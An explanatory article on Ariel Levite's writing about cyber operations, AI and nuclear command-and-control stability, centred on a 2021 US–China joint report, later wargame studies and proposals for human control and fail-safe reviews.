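# Ariel Levite on AI, nuclear deterrence and strategic stability

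## Who is Ariel Levite, and what has he said about AI and nuclear weapons?

Ariel (Eli) Levite is a former Israeli nuclear and arms control official. He now works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he writes on nuclear policy, cyber operations and the resilience of digital systems. Much of his recent writing on nuclear risk concerns what could happen if one nuclear-armed state breaks into the computer networks behind another state's nuclear forces. He has written far less about AI. His only known discussion of AI in nuclear forces is in an April 2021 report he wrote with six American and Chinese colleagues. The report is more than forty pages long and has about half a dozen short passages on AI. Their gist is that AI could make escalation by mistake more likely if states build it into their warning and command systems without great care.

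### From arms control to cyber operations

Levite began as a researcher and spent five years at Tel Aviv University's Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies before he entered government, according to his Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Ariel (Eli) Levite*. His early books were *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) and a study of offence and defence in Israeli military doctrine (1989).

According to the OECD's speaker biography, *Ariel Levite*, he headed the defence ministry's Bureau of International Security and Arms Control and later became deputy national security adviser for defence policy. He also took part in the Arms Control and Regional Security talks, a multilateral Middle East negotiation of the early 1990s, and recorded his recollections of them in *ACRS Oral History Project* (Levite, 2020). After two years at Stanford, he joined the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission and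 was its principal deputy director general for policy from 2002 to 2007.

He therefore started working on computer networks late, after working on nuclear issues. His home country neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, a policy known as opacity, and he published an essay on that policy in 2011. In his work on cyber operations, he often writes about secrecy, mostly as a source of danger, because people in one secret programme rarely know what people in another are doing.

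Levite has been at Carnegie since 2008. He has also been a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs since 2024, according to his Delphi Forum conference biography.

### The nuclear terms, in one example

His argument depends on a few terms from nuclear strategy, which an invented example can explain. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, have 100 nuclear missiles each. A could destroy 90 of B's missiles in a surprise attack, but B would still have ten, enough to ruin A's largest cities. B therefore has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If A has one too, neither country gains by attacking, and neither has to hurry in a crisis. This situation is called *strategic stability*, in which no nuclear-armed rival believes a first strike would work or feels pressure to use its weapons early.

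The ten surviving missiles are useless, though, if B's leaders never learn of the attack or cannot get an order through. B therefore needs *NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), which is the people, sensors, networks and supporting systems that a state uses to warn of attack, make decisions and pass orders. Writing in 2021, Levite and his co-authors include power supplies, since a missile base without electricity may be as cut off as one without a radio. They also expect NC3 to let the leadership use the weapons at any moment while always preventing anyone else from using them, and these requirements are in tension.

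Suppose B fears that A could cut B's lines of command. B might adopt *launch on warning*, which means launching its missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. The missiles then don't have to survive the attack, but a false alarm can start a nuclear war. Or B might choose *pre-delegation*, which gives lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. A can then no longer prevent retaliation by cutting the lines, but a commander who loses contact because of a broken cable may believe that war has begun.

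The United States has itself used pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers open *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* with formerly top-secret instructions, issued under a presidential authorization of May 1957, on what the US military could do with its nuclear weapons when there was no time to wait for the president.

Both remedies can add to *crisis instability*, the pressure to strike first or early in a crisis for fear of being unable to strike later. If A knows that B may fire on a mistaken radar reading, A has a reason to strike quickly.

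*Entanglement* is the sharing of satellites, radars, networks or missile forces between nuclear and conventional missions. For example, country B might use one satellite both to guide its navy and to watch for nuclear attack. If country A disables the satellite to win a battle at sea, B also loses the satellite's warning of incoming missiles and can't be sure that A was targeting only its navy. Such a case is plausible because China's rocket force probably handles both conventional and nuclear missiles, and some Chinese early-warning radars may also serve both purposes.

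Hacking makes each of these problems worse. B's technicians might find A's software inside the warning network. A may have put it there only to check that B was not about to attack, but the same access could let A disable the network, and B cannot tell from the intrusion which A intends. Most of what Levite has written on cyber operations and nuclear weapons is about this ambiguity.

### Two early texts on cyber conflict

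The record starts in 2017 with *Understanding Cyber Conflict: Fourteen Analogies*, which Levite edited with George Perkovich, an American nuclear specialist who was then a vice president at Carnegie. The book is about cyber conflict, which its contributors compare with older forms of conflict, and it includes the chapter by Feaver and Geers on pre-delegation. Levite was an editor of the book, so other people's chapters are weak evidence of his own views.

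In February 2018 Levite gave Cis Magazine an interview titled *Adopting Nuclear Experiences to the Cyber World*. The interviewer started from the premise that governments and experts had argued about nuclear weapons for two decades, until the 1970s, before they reached international agreements, and that cyber security was running into similar problems after thirty years. Levite was asked which parts of the nuclear experience carry over. Here too the interview compares nuclear weapons with cyber operations, so it would be a stretch to quote it as a statement about AI.

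### How the 2021 joint report came about

By then Levite was already working on the text that matters most for AI. In 2017 Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank, began a joint project on cyber operations and nuclear stability, which led to the working paper *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). Its seven authors, in the printed order, are Ariel Levite, Lyu Jinghua, George Perkovich, Lu Chuanying, Xu Manshu, Li Bin and Yang Fan. Carnegie's website lists Perkovich first, so the paper is also cited as Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021).

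Levite, Lyu and Perkovich were on the Carnegie team, and the other four authors made up the Chinese team. The teams held working meetings in Washington in March 2017 and in Beijing in June 2017, October 2018 and November 2019. They also held seminars in Shanghai and Beijing and more than ten online sessions. Carnegie in one place calls this a three-year dialogue, while the head of the Shanghai institute writes in his foreword that the work took four years. Once the English draft was final, both teams went through the Chinese translation word by word, and the paper came out in both languages.

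The Americans whom the teams consulted included Robert Schmidle, a retired general and former deputy commander of US Cyber Command. The fourteen Chinese experts included scholars from the military's National Defense University and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. Before settling the project's terms, the participants made sure that both governments would welcome it, though neither government promised to endorse the findings.

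The authors worked only from public sources, and they write that they do not know the details of either country's ability to attack the other's NC3 or to defend its own. They used public sources partly so that officials would have an unclassified text, in two languages, that they could discuss without revealing secrets. Relying on these sources also limits what the paper can prove. The authors reason about what could happen from known features of the systems and a few public incidents, and they offer no inside evidence that either country has penetrated the other's nuclear networks.

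They chose the United States and China, for which stability is unusually hard to define. The United States accepts that it and Russia can destroy each other, and decades of talks rest on that, but it has never accepted the same principle with China. Chinese experts fear an American first strike that would leave China unable to retaliate. American experts worry less about a Chinese nuclear attack than about China using force against its neighbours, some of them US allies. The paper defines stability in a way that covers both concerns, as a situation in which neither side would start a war against the other or its allies and, if war came anyway, neither would think a first strike on the other's strategic forces feasible.

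Levite's own opinion is difficult to pick out because the paper has seven authors. They write "we" where they agree, and elsewhere they attribute positions to "Chinese participants" or "U.S. experts". No sentence is attributed to Levite alone, even in the passages on AI, one of which only relays a warning from other analysts. He put his name to those passages, so it is fair to hold him to them, but the paper doesn't show whether he pressed for them or how much weight he gives AI relative to the other dangers it covers.

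### The articles without AI

Two shorter pieces give some indication, because in them Levite had fewer people to agree with. In April 2021, the month of the joint report, he and Perkovich summarised the project for a defence news site in Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021). They name five things that aggravate the danger between the United States and China:

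- Both countries keep their arsenals and command systems secret.
- A victim can hardly tell spying from preparation for an attack.
- Parts of each command system serve conventional and nuclear forces alike.
- Malicious software can spread to places its makers never intended.
- Cyber operators and nuclear officers seldom work together.

AI is not one of the five points on the list, and the article does not mention it elsewhere.

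Levite wrote the other piece, *Can the World Avoid a Cyber-Nuclear Catastrophe?*, alone. The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine, published it in June 2022, a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It divides the threat that cyber weapons pose to nuclear operations into three levels. The physical level covers supporting equipment such as power supplies and warning satellites. The digital level is the command system itself. The cognitive level is decision-makers' understanding of events, which an intrusion could distort during a crisis.

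He also describes two dangers beyond the rivalry between two states. A third party could set two nuclear powers against each other with a *false-flag operation*, an attack disguised so that someone else is blamed. A cyber attack could also hit civilian nuclear plants and spent-fuel stores, whose safety depends on constant monitoring. He does not mention AI here either, although the article centres on warning systems and decisions under pressure, the topics where the joint report had discussed it.

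In both articles, Levite's argument about nuclear risk did not depend on AI. Where he discussed AI at all in 2021 and 2022, he treated it as something that would worsen an existing danger. This does not mean he thinks AI is unimportant, since both articles are short, are about cyber operations, and appeared before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject in foreign policy.

### Since 2022

His later publications have moved towards civilian technology. *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2024) examines how dependent societies have become on a few providers of cloud computing, and how governments and companies could manage the risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Levite responded in Just Security with *Our Lives Depend on the Cloud. Now What?*, which mentions AI only as a business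 that the big cloud companies want to control and as a technology already interwoven with their services. Like his earlier work, the article deals with systems so complex that their own operators lose track of what depends on what, but it does not mention nuclear weapons.

He still works on nuclear issues. Carnegie's list of his recent work includes two pieces he wrote with his colleague Toby Dalton, one on the nuclear threshold and one on responsible conduct in nuclear energy. His profile at Harvard's Belfer Center, *Ariel E. Levite*, describes his research as covering the commercial and military uses of nuclear energy and the resilience problems of digital life. It does not mention AI and lists no publications. The Delphi Forum, a Greek conference organisation, has announced him as a speaker at two events without giving panel titles or any of his remarks.

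Levite is not known to have discussed AI and nuclear weapons together in any later article, interview or talk. His known views on the subject therefore date from April 2021, before today's AI systems existed, and all of them come from writing he shared with six co-authors.

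## How could AI make nuclear escalation more likely, on his account?

Levite and his co-authors base their case about AI on their argument about hacking. As in the example of countries A and B, a state that finds foreign software in its NC3 can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, and it may assume an attack because its nuclear forces are at stake. Perkovich and colleagues quote a veteran cyber operator as saying "when you are in, you are in", meaning that an intruder can do either.

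### Why states break in anyway

States often have defensive reasons for such intrusions. A state may want early warning of an attack, or reassurance that none is coming. If a rival raises its nuclear alert, only detailed intelligence may show whether the rival is preparing to strike or is afraid of being struck. Some intruders may want the rival to find them, since leaders who doubt that their launch orders will get through may be slower to make nuclear threats. In an extreme crisis, an intruder could also try to stop the rival's weapons from working. Levite added in The National Interest that this temptation would be strongest if a cyber attack seemed to let a government avoid bombing the missiles, which would be much riskier.

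The victim then has to find out quickly whether it faces a fault, an accident or an attack, who is behind it, and whether worse is coming. Even long investigations rarely answer all of these questions, according to the joint report. American and Chinese beliefs make a misreading even easier. The United States has used cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme to try to stop missiles before launch. If China thinks its own missiles are the next target, it could mistake any intrusion for an American attack on its deterrent, whoever was responsible. Chinese operators assume Washington knows that China's arsenal is too small to disarm the United States, so they may not realise how threatening their own spying looks.

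In Defense One, Perkovich and Levite describe how such a misreading could turn a small clash into a nuclear one. Ships or aircraft collide, a skirmish follows, and leaders on both sides feel they must show resolve. China might use cyber operations to hold back American forces near its coast and, in doing so, get into command systems that also serve American nuclear forces. Neither government wants a nuclear war at any point, but the five factors the article lists all make it harder for either side to see that about the other.

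In his 2022 article, Levite was most alarmed that a cyber attack could have physical, digital or cognitive effects the attacker did not intend. He also thought a potential victim would be anxious even without an attack, because command systems mix old and new parts and their owners struggle to keep track of how those parts are connected.

### Scenarios and consequences in the joint report

Perkovich and colleagues single out four types of scenario:

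1. A state spies inside the core of a rival's NC3. The rival finds the intruder and concludes that war is near.
2. A state spies on something that only supports NC3 or connects to it, such as a power supply or a radar that also serves conventional forces. It may not know about the nuclear link, but the rival can draw the same conclusion.
3. A state attacks one of these shared or supporting systems for purely conventional reasons. The attack damages the rival's nuclear functions, or the rival believes that was the purpose.
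4. Two states suspect each other, and one of them fears that its NC3 is open to hackers. It mistakes a malfunction or a human error for a cyber attack, or receives a false warning of incoming missiles, and overreacts.

AI appears only in the fourth, which is also the only one that needs no intruder.

The authors expect four kinds of consequence. A government that believes it is about to lose control of its nuclear weapons might fire them while it still can. A weapon might go off by accident or without authority, for example if broken communications keep leaders from revoking launch authority they gave a local commander. A crisis might escalate because malware has spread from a conventional target into NC3, or because one side blames the other for a malfunction. Over the longer term, the two countries might race to build more arms and adopt riskier ways of controlling them, and the authors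 mention AI again here. They suspect the worst long-term effect would be a state losing confidence in its own deterrent. They consider unintended effects the most important risk the two governments could tackle soon, though not the greatest challenge to stability between them.

### What the authors write about AI

Two of the six passages on AI contain little argument. The authors list AI in their summary, along with anti-satellite weapons and space warfare, as a new capability that will cause concern. They note in their review of earlier research that some analysts, including Mark Fitzpatrick, expect AI in NC3 to make many of the cyber risks worse.

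In a third passage, the authors argue that adding AI to early warning, reconnaissance and command further complicates NC3 systems, and that both the operators and the adversary may understand them less as a result. Engineers have modified these systems piece by piece over many years, and even the few people cleared to study them can hardly understand them in full. The authors don't explain why AI would complicate them more than other new software, but one reason is that engineers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing its rules, so often nobody can say why it gave a particular answer. An officer who can't tell why a program has raised an alarm will struggle to judge whether to believe it.

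Complexity may also have a benefit that the authors leave out. In a 2026 article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that complicated, diffuse networks leave an attacker less sure that a cyber attack will do lasting damage. This makes a deliberate first strike less attractive, although inadvertent or accidental nuclear use becomes more likely. But the benefit she describes comes from duplicate nodes and spare pathways, and adding AI to a network doesn't in itself provide either.

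The authors cover the fourth scenario in a single sentence, stating that such misreadings become more likely as AI enters NC3. They give no mechanism or example. The claim seems to follow from the point about complexity, since operators who don't understand a system will find it harder to tell its faults from sabotage.

Later the authors warn that mistaken or unintended escalation could become more likely if states build AI into warning and command systems "without great care". They make the same point about any software, hardware or practice that introduces new weaknesses. Their example is Dead Hand, a system that the Soviet Union developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances. It shows how a measure meant to guarantee retaliation can add a danger of its own. The warning is less hypothetical now than in 2021. The Nuclear Threat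 Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) reports that states are already integrating AI into nuclear systems and lack the safety and security frameworks to manage the consequences.

In the remaining passage, the authors write that a state may turn to AI out of fear. If it no longer trusts its NC3, it may feel pressure to compensate by pre-delegating launch authority or by bringing AI into analysis and decision-making. Their fourth scenario includes launch on warning as another such reaction.

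Together, these passages form a loop, although the authors never connect the steps themselves. Fear of hackers leads a state to bring AI into its decisions. The AI makes NC3 harder to understand and may give hackers new ways in. The state then mistakes more faults for attacks, its confidence in the system falls again, and it has more reason to automate or to launch on warning. Each step is only a possibility, and the loop would break if the AI worked well enough to restore confidence.

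Horowitz (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, offers some support for the link between lost confidence and risky automation. He concludes that the less confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capability, the more likely they seem to integrate AI in dangerous ways. He stresses that it is still early, and he expects experience to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. That would weaken the loop over time.

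### How suspicion changes the meaning of an alarm

Suspicion can do a lot of harm even if the warning equipment stays exactly the same. The following example is an illustration and not Levite's own. An alarm catches 99% of attacks and sounds falsely in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. If *p* is the chance of attack that leaders assume before the alarm sounds, the chance after it sounds is

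0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

In calm times, leaders think the chance of attack at any check is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million checks, they would expect 100 attacks and about 10,000 false alarms. The alarm would catch 99 of those attacks, so when it sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 1%, and the sensible response is to look for the fault.

Now suppose they find foreign software in the warning network during a crisis and raise their estimate to 1 in 100. Over 10,000 checks they would expect 100 attacks, 99 of them caught, and only about ten false alarms. The same alarm now means about a 91% chance of attack. Even if the software was there only to spy and did not affect the sensor, its discovery has made a false alarm far more dangerous, because they are more likely to believe it.

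AI could change the false-alarm rate too. Suppose new software in the warning system raises it tenfold, to 1 in 100. During the crisis, an alarm would then mean only a 50% chance of attack, and leaders who knew about the change should take the alarm less seriously. If nobody has noticed the change, leaders will still believe the chance is 91%. The harm in this example comes from operators not knowing how often their system errs, so the authors' point about comprehension matters more than their general remark that new technology brings new flaws.

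Real warning systems use more than one sensor. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality detected nothing during the crisis, the chance of attack would fall from 91% to about 9%. But that won't reassure leaders much if they think hackers may have blinded the second sensor. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* ranks attacks that exploit trust in data as the most dangerous for escalation, and the cognitive effects Levite describes are of the same kind.

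### Early warning, intelligence, command and targeting

In their passages on AI, the authors give the most attention to early warning. They expect AI to complicate warning systems and make false alarms of missile attack more likely, but they don't specify which sensors or programs.

They say less about intelligence. They list reconnaissance among the functions that states will enhance with AI, and "analysis" among the tasks that a nervous state might give it. They do not discuss what material an AI would analyse or how its mistakes would reach a president. In discussing command, they mention AI in decision-making and offer Dead Hand as a warning, but they don't consider an AI that orders a launch itself or distinguish it from one that only advises.

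Neither the joint report nor Levite's other known writing on nuclear risk discusses AI in targeting, including the possibility that it could find hidden missiles or submarines. That prospect worries other analysts because it would expose the forces a state needs for retaliation. The joint report does discuss threats to China's ability to retaliate, including American conventional strikes, missile defences and cyber operations, but AI is not among them.

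In the joint report, AI affects second-strike confidence by making a state distrust its own command system. Country B's ten surviving missiles may be safe, but its leaders doubt that an order would reach them or that the warning on the screen is real. Hiding the missiles better would not remove these doubts. Perkovich and colleagues similarly argue that as China's arsenal grows, more weapons might survive an attack, but that it is unclear whether they would make the force less vulnerable to hackers, and that new systems could give hackers more targets.

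### A test with 580 players

There are almost no records of how leaders behave when hackers threaten NC3, so researchers have used wargames. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. The game tested cyber operations and did not include AI.

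Each team, usually of four to six people, played the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country. In the first round, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave teams a way to hack the neighbour's NC3, a weakness in their own NC3, both, or neither. They described the hack and the weakness in almost the same words, saying that an attack would probably succeed and would stop all nuclear launches for an unknown length of time.

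| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first round | Used nuclear weapons, second round |
|---|---|---|
| A hack and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A hack only | 41% | 21% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

These results count against the joint report's claim that fear of losing NC3 could push a state to fire first. No team with only a weakness used nuclear weapons. On these teams, 60% of players in the first round and 48% in the second believed the weakness had made them more restrained. Some doubted their weapons would work. These teams were also the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second round, contrary to the joint report's expectation that anxiety about hacking would raise alert levels. Their restraint fits better with a possibility the report mentions only briefly, that an intrusion might deter its victim.

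Schneider and colleagues cite the joint report as an example of the view that cyber attacks create pressure for early nuclear use. The sentence they quote comes from the foreword by Chen Dongxiao, the head of the Shanghai institute, not from the seven authors. But the seven authors make much the same claim in their list of consequences, so Schneider and colleagues' result is still relevant to that claim.

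Confidence in the hack proved more dangerous than fear of being hacked. In the second round, 82% of the teams with only a hack used it, as did 92% of those that also had a weakness. More than 30% of the teams without a hack included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned counterforce, or attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces and their command systems. Twenty of them relied on the hack, nineteen combined it with strikes by other means, and only four planned such strikes without it. This supports the joint report's view that NC3 is a tempting target. It fits less well with the hope Levite described in 2022, that hacking could spare a government riskier means, because nearly half of these plans combined the hack with other strikes. The joint report also concentrates on the victim's fear, and on this evidence it should have said more about the attacker's overconfidence.

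The findings on pre-delegation and automation support the part of the argument that matters most for AI. Many teams with a weakness planned to give lower commanders launch authority or to automate the launch. One authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, so hacking alone could have started a nuclear war. Another wanted to move its NC3 "to an autonomous level". Some teams intended these steps to show the neighbour that hacking would not protect it from retaliation. The players were willing to give up human control to protect their ability to retaliate, as Perkovich and colleagues had feared. The evidence comes from the teams' written plans and survey answers, and the players did not have to live with the results of automation.

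The game did not test the fourth scenario, because players received intelligence reports stating plainly that the neighbour could disable their NC3. They never had to decide whether a strange signal was a fault, spying or an attack. The two countries in the game were also equally strong, unlike the United States and China, and only about 16% of the players had nuclear expertise.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did vary AI in a smaller set of games. In early 2023, researchers ran randomised crisis simulations for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. They varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on strategy. The result casts some doubt on the idea that an adversary's AI is destabilising because outsiders can't understand it. It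 doesn't bear on the other risk raised in the joint report, that a state might stop understanding its own AI.

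## What lessons does he draw from nuclear and cyber arms control?

Levite does not think rules for other technologies can simply copy nuclear arms control. He explained why, with cyber weapons in mind, in the 2018 interview with Cis Magazine.

### Why the nuclear treaty is a poor model

His main comparison is with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. He attributes the treaty largely to the distribution of power at the time. The United States dominated the international system, the Soviet Union was also very powerful, and when their interests coincided they could impose their will on most other countries. No two states can do that today, because power has moved to larger bodies such as the European Union, to multinational companies and even to individuals. American and Russian interests in cyberspace also differ widely.

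The treaty was also an unequal bargain. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and committed to eventual disarmament, while the others gained a recognised right to acquire much of the technology for civilian use. Many governments refused to agree until they had these terms, and many are now unhappy with them. Levite thinks very few important countries would accept such a deal for cyber weapons.

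The nuclear regime also relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that civilian programmes stayed civilian. Levite doubts that anyone could verify cyber technology in the same way. His remarks on definitions suggest that this is because cyber weapons and cyber spying share much the same tools. An inspector would therefore be no better able than the technicians in country B to tell what a suspicious program was for.

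Another drawback of the IAEA as a model is that its members are governments. Some of the most important players in cyberspace are companies, so Levite prefers the example of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and gives private groups a role. He also never expected the UN's group of governmental experts on cyber security to get much beyond general and ambiguous language, and in 2017 it failed to agree on a report.

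States also use the two kinds of weapon differently. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually convinced governments that nobody should use nuclear weapons again. But more and more people believe that a cyber attack can be small, temporary and reversible, and such attacks keep multiplying. Cyber weapons have spread far more widely than nuclear weapons. Levite concluded that it was "practically impossible to contemplate traditional forms of arms control in cyberspace".

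This conclusion depends on taking a near-universal treaty as the standard. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements with each other about how their forces should behave. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest two of these as models for AI, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Neither needed the consent of companies or other countries. Compliance was also easier to judge than it is for cyber operations, because a captain can see how a rival's ship behaves, while hackers conceal their activity.

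### Norms between rivals

Levite still wanted governments to work on norms. He argued that rivals would not need norms if they trusted each other, but that norms are pointless or even harmful when distrust is total. He thought they were useful between these extremes, and placed the nuclear powers there because they have cooperated through many crises without ever overcoming their distrust. He was less sure about cyberspace, saying only that he was inclined to think something useful was possible.

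Levite also saw reason to persist because civilian life depends far more on digital technology than it ever did on nuclear energy, which makes rules harder to write but more necessary. He took encouragement from climate policy, where progress does not require every country to join, and where China became more active after the United States began to back away from the Paris Agreement. The comparison overstates the prospects for cyber diplomacy, because a country that cuts its emissions alone still slows warming a little, whereas giving up hacking alone may mean losing intelligence and getting nothing in return.

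He said governments' two priorities should be to commit not to launch premeditated cyber attacks that would cause widespread suffering or upset international stability, and to reduce the chances of miscalculation and unintended escalation.

### The remedies in the joint report

Unintended escalation was also the main concern of the remedies that Levite and his six co-authors proposed in their 2021 report for the Carnegie Endowment. Most of these are rules of conduct for two governments. The authors begin with a step that each could take alone and in complete secrecy, which is to review its own cyber operations at five levels:

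- A national policy authority considers how people at home and abroad would react if they discovered the operation.
- Technical specialists judge whether the tool will work as intended without spreading, and what would happen if someone captured it and turned it on other targets.
- Commanders keep the operation under the control of an authorised chain of command.
- Intelligence officials weigh the likely gains against the sources and methods that exposure would cost.
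- Lawyers examine both the tool and the particular operation.

The authors expect well-briefed leaders to be cautious, because those leaders would have to explain a disaster to political rivals, citizens and the world. Most teams in the 580-player wargame were ready to use their hack, which gives some reason to doubt this, although the game did not put the hack through technical and intelligence reviews of this kind.

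A more ambitious step would be a mutual promise not to hack into the core of each other's NC3. In the fullest version, the two governments would agree on a general description of what is off limits, such as command posts, early-warning systems, the weapons and the links between them. Alternatively, each could give the other a list. A list would reveal what a government values most, but a government that names nothing must accept that the other may enter its core systems by accident without breaking the promise.

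The least demanding version requires no lists. A government that found an intruder in its core NC3 would notify the suspect, who would withdraw or offer a reassuring explanation. An innocent suspect could help find the culprit. The authors also consider promises that would lapse once fighting began, though that is when a misread intrusion could do the most harm.

They would require any deliberate attack on nuclear weapons or NC3, including by hacking, to be approved by the same authority that can order nuclear use. Leaders have always kept decisions about attacking such targets for themselves, but it is unclear whether this covers hacking. Leaders would also be accountable for what their hackers did without express permission.

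The two countries could agree to spare early-warning and other strategic satellites from some or all attacks. They might forbid spoofing, which sends false signals, but allow jamming, which only blocks real ones, because false signals are more likely to set off a false alarm. The authors think such a deal may be easier to reach than a promise covering all of NC3, since neither side would have to reveal where its nuclear network begins and ends. Each government would also restrain allies over whom it has considerable influence, and hackers who act on its orders, work from its territory or use tools it developed.

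The authors are inconsistent on pre-delegation. They suggest that each country could reassure the other that it will not give launch authority to local commanders. A few lines later they mention pre-delegation as a possible hedge in case communications fail, and leave it to other writers to discuss its merits.

The authors mention AI only once among their remedies, when they warn about careless integration. They propose no measure to go with that warning, and they don't include AI among the topics they suggest for talks.

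### Where the American and Chinese participants disagreed

Chinese participants generally welcomed staying out of NC3. They believed that the United States was able and willing to attack China's command systems, and that restraint would ease the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and keep it on higher alert. They would have given up little in return, because they doubted that China could attack American NC3 as effectively.

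The American experts considered the promise unwise or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, and they did not want to give up a way to limit its ability to escalate with missiles. They also doubted that China would keep its word, and neither side could verify the other's restraint. They preferred that Washington study the risks of such operations in classified assessments and tabletop exercises.

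The roles were reversed on third parties. The Americans saw a shared interest in controlling them and thought Washington would regard Chinese steps as a meaningful gesture, but the Chinese experts doubted that such commitments were politically feasible at the time.

American and Chinese experts also disagreed about openness. American experts consider China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first unverifiable, and they value frank talks about capabilities and doctrine far more. In the traditional Chinese view, ambiguity about China's forces helps to offset American advantages. Some Chinese experts also object to discussing military cyber doctrine before the two countries agree on basic matters such as sovereignty in cyberspace. Each side tended to favour measures that would burden it less than the other.

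All the participants still agreed that the two governments should quickly start a dialogue on cyber risks to NC3. The Chinese participants worried that the stronger party would gain more from a dialogue, a fear the Americans thought unfounded. The authors suggested using the existing hotline between the two defence ministries in crises. They wanted each government to begin with internal reviews and exercises, then move to talks, and negotiate restraints only if the talks went well and relations improved.

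### Waiting for a close call

A year later, in The National Interest, Levite was gloomier about much the same set of options. He wrote that even admitting the problem would meet resistance because it would draw attention to weaknesses that officials prefer to handle in secret and cannot fix quickly. Closer policy scrutiny of cyber operations could put them at risk, as could breaking down the barriers between cyber and nuclear staff. He included public statements of policy among the steps with such drawbacks, and called agreements with other governments "unpalatable". Some of the options would also be slow and expensive. He concluded that the world might have to wait for "a true close call" before governments seriously considered them.

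According to the article, the kind of oversight that the joint report recommended as being in each country's own interest also has a downside. Both can be right, because a review that makes leaders cautious will also stop some operations that intelligence agencies want. There is some historical support for his pessimism, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a close call inside a secret system may go unnoticed abroad, in which case only one of the two governments learns from it.

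### Which lessons carry over to AI

Levite has not applied these lessons to AI himself, and they appear to carry over unevenly. His point about companies fits AI even better than it fits hacking. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that commercial firms largely drive AI's progress, outside direct government control. She adds that the people who build the leading models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Levite described a similar gap between cyber and nuclear staff, but both groups work for the same government.

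The number of parties is less of an obstacle. Almost anyone can use AI, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a rule about AI in NC3 needs far fewer signatures than a rule about AI in general. It could also apply equally to all nine. Countries without nuclear weapons may still object. Su and colleagues report that some officials from these countries fear a principle of human control could legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the principle from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider backing. The officials' objection partly resembles the resentment Levite saw over the NPT.

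Verification looks as hard for AI as Levite thought it was for cyber weapons, because satellites cannot inspect the software inside a secret command system. But governments have strong reasons to spy and few to let a machine start a nuclear war, so a promise to keep humans in charge may need less verification than limits on cyber weapons. The joint report describes an exception, a frightened state that automates because it no longer trusts its lines of command.

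### Human control and fail-safe reviews

China and the United States made such a promise in November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to consider the risks of AI carefully. No known close call involving AI prompted the statement. It fits Levite's 2018 view, that wary rivals can agree on norms, better than his 2022 pessimism.

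The promise of "human control" was also easy to make, because it took no weapon or source of intelligence away from either side and left the term undefined. On a narrow reading, a president who ordered a launch because an AI had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles would have kept the promise. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review goes further and requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

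Su and colleagues want governments to work out what human oversight means for each nuclear function. Like Levite, they expect little from sweeping prohibitions because states want the military advantage, so they suggest rules about behaviour. But they also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they consider achievable because they believe no state operates one yet. The ban might have to cover every system that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, or states could evade it by calling a system conventional. This wider ban would be much harder to negotiate because it would also affect conventional forces.

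They also propose hotlines for AI incidents and think these could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. They consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic because nuclear powers have poor relations and unequal technology. They prefer to use existing forums and suggest a study by UN disarmament bodies, in which Levite had little faith.

Fail-safe reviews suit his reasoning better. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 Williams called for all countries with nuclear weapons to carry out new reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. She argues that these assumptions may no longer hold, and that it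 is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on an AI's assessments or have no time to question them.

A government could carry out such a review alone and in secret, without a treaty or an agreed definition of AI. It would still face a problem that Levite raised in 2022, because the reviewers would need access to programmes that are kept separate for secrecy.

### American and Chinese steps in 2026

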